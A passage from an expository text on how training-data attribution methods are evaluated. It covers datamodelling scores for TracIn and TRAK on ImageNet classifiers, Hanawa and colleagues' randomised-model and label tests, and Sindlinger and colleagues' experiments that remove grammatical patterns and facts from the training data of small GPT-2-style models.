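Li and colleagues calculated this score for classifiers trained on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using 1,000 test photographs. The table shows results for two attribution methods, with and without the learned weights for different groups of parameters:

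| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, learned weights | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, as a gradient product | .114 | .239 | .097 | .176 |
| TRAK | .169 | .233 | .148 | .167 |

Learning the weights clearly helps, but the best correlation is only .239. Its square is about .06, so the scores account for about 6% of the variation in the ranking of the subsets. Noise in retraining lowers this figure, and more training runs per subset would show by how much.

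As Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out, the linear datamodelling score measures only the average effect, so it would miss examples that make predictions more or less variable. It also uses random groups of training examples, for which adding up individual scores tends to work best. A method could rank these groups well by estimating thousands of small effects correctly and still be wrong about the photograph it ranks highest. To test an explanation of an error, one would need to remove the photographs ranked highest for the misclassified image, retrain several times, and compare the results with those from removing random photographs of the same classes.

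### Neighbours with the expected label

The label factor in the last layer's gradient favours examples that share a label, even in an untrained network. If an influence method returns other cats for a photograph of a cat, that therefore shows little about what the network learned from them, though people often judge a method by whether its highest-ranked examples seem sensible in this way.

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed three minimum requirements for methods that explain a prediction by showing similar training examples. One is the randomised-model test, a counterpart of Adebayo and colleagues' test for pixel maps. It ranks the training examples with a trained network and again with a randomly initialised one. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the method's explanations can't reflect what the trained network learned.

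The identical-class test checks whether the top training example has the label the network gave the test input. The identical-subclass test randomly merges the original classes into two larger ones, such as one containing cats, lorries and frogs. A network is then trained to predict only the larger classes, and the test checks whether the top example for a correctly classified cat is another cat. This test is harder to pass by matching labels alone, because the network is not trained on the original labels.

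The table shows the average share of test inputs that passed each of the last two tests:

| Method | Randomised model | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between gradients | Passed | .996 | .753 |
| RelatIF | Passed | .779 | .659 |
| Product of gradients | Passed | .701 | .403 |
| Classical influence function | Passed | .372 | .309 |
| Cosine between activations in all layers | Failed | .871 | .738 |
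| Cosine between input features | Failed | .669 | .621 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine between gradients, which did best on both tests of labels. Such tests are weak evidence of faithfulness, because comparing the inputs directly (last row) doesn't use the network at all, yet it found an example from the right subclass twice as often as the influence function did. The method in the second-to-last row failed the randomised-model test but came close to the best subclass score.

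Hanawa and colleagues use the two label tests to check plausibility, meaning whether an explanation would convince a user, and only the randomised-model test to check faithfulness. Influence functions do badly on the label tests partly because outliers dominate their rankings, and an outlier can have a large effect without looking relevant. As with pixel maps, passing the randomised-model test is only a minimum requirement.

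If a network misclassifies a sheep as a dog, the identical-class test requires the top-ranked training example to be a dog. Passing the test only confirms the prediction, which the engineer already knew. It doesn't show whether removing that example from the training data would change the prediction, or whether any other dog would explain the prediction equally well.

### Removing a property from the training data

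A stronger test starts with a property that researchers know the model learned from particular training examples. Sindlinger and colleagues ran such a test on small GPT-2-style language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They studied four grammatical patterns, such as the use of "anymore" in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". They also studied facts, such as which country's capital is Warsaw.

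For each property, they removed the training sentences that contained it and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the second model got wrong. This difference is good evidence that the full model's success on these items depended on the removed sentences. They then calculated influence scores for the full model and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences for each item contained the property.

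The results varied greatly between properties. In the largest model, the share of relevant sentences reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", at most 51% for words such as "anymore" and for the word order of questions such as "Which girls ran?", and 30% for reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself". For facts, the best results were 35% in a model trained on a general collection of texts and 26% in one trained on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and gradient similarity without curvature was consistently the weakest method.

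These figures use the difference between a sentence's influence on the correct version and its influence on the incorrect one. This helps isolate the property because the two versions are otherwise the same, but someone must know the correct answer and supply a suitable alternative. When Sindlinger and colleagues used only the correct version, the ranking changed little for three of the properties. For reflexive pronouns and words such as "anymore", the correct version alone was not enough to bring up the relevant sentences.

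They also compared influence with BM25, a standard search method that matches words and does not use the model. For reflexive pronouns, every sentence BM25 found was relevant, and on questions it did as well as the best influence method. It did worse on the other properties. A high share of relevant sentences is therefore not always evidence that influence scores describe the model, since word matching can produce the same list.

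Many of the highest-ranked sentences without the property were still related to it. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, contains a pronoun that agrees with "boy", so it might help a model learn when to use "himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Some of these sentences may have helped the model guess the right answer without learning the fact.

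Another weakness of the test of facts is that filtering out the relevant sentences had little effect on the models. Accuracy on the facts that the training text supported fell by only 3.7 points in the general model and 3.2 points in the Wikipedia model. Only 52 facts for the general model and 261 for the Wikipedia model met the condition that the full model knew them and the filtered model didn't. Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

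The grammatical filter gives better evidence about the cause, at least for words such as "anymore", where filtering lowered the largest model's accuracy from 86% to 54%. But even for these words, the result shows only that the filtered sentences mattered as a group. Sindlinger and colleagues did not remove the ten highest-ranked sentences and retrain, so they can't tell whether those sentences had more effect than others with the same property. They cite concurrent work on 15 grammatical patterns that comes closer to testing this. In that work, removing the most influential sentences that the filters had missed reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

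All of this evidence concerns text. For an image classifier, researchers could remove every training photograph that shows a dog with a sheep and train several new networks on the rest. They could then select sheep photographs that the original networks usually misclassify as dogs and the new ones usually classify correctly. For each of these, they could check whether the original networks' influence scores rank the removed photographs highly. Retraining with the same number of other dog photographs removed instead would show whether the improvement came from removing pictures with sheep in them or from having fewer dogs in the training set.
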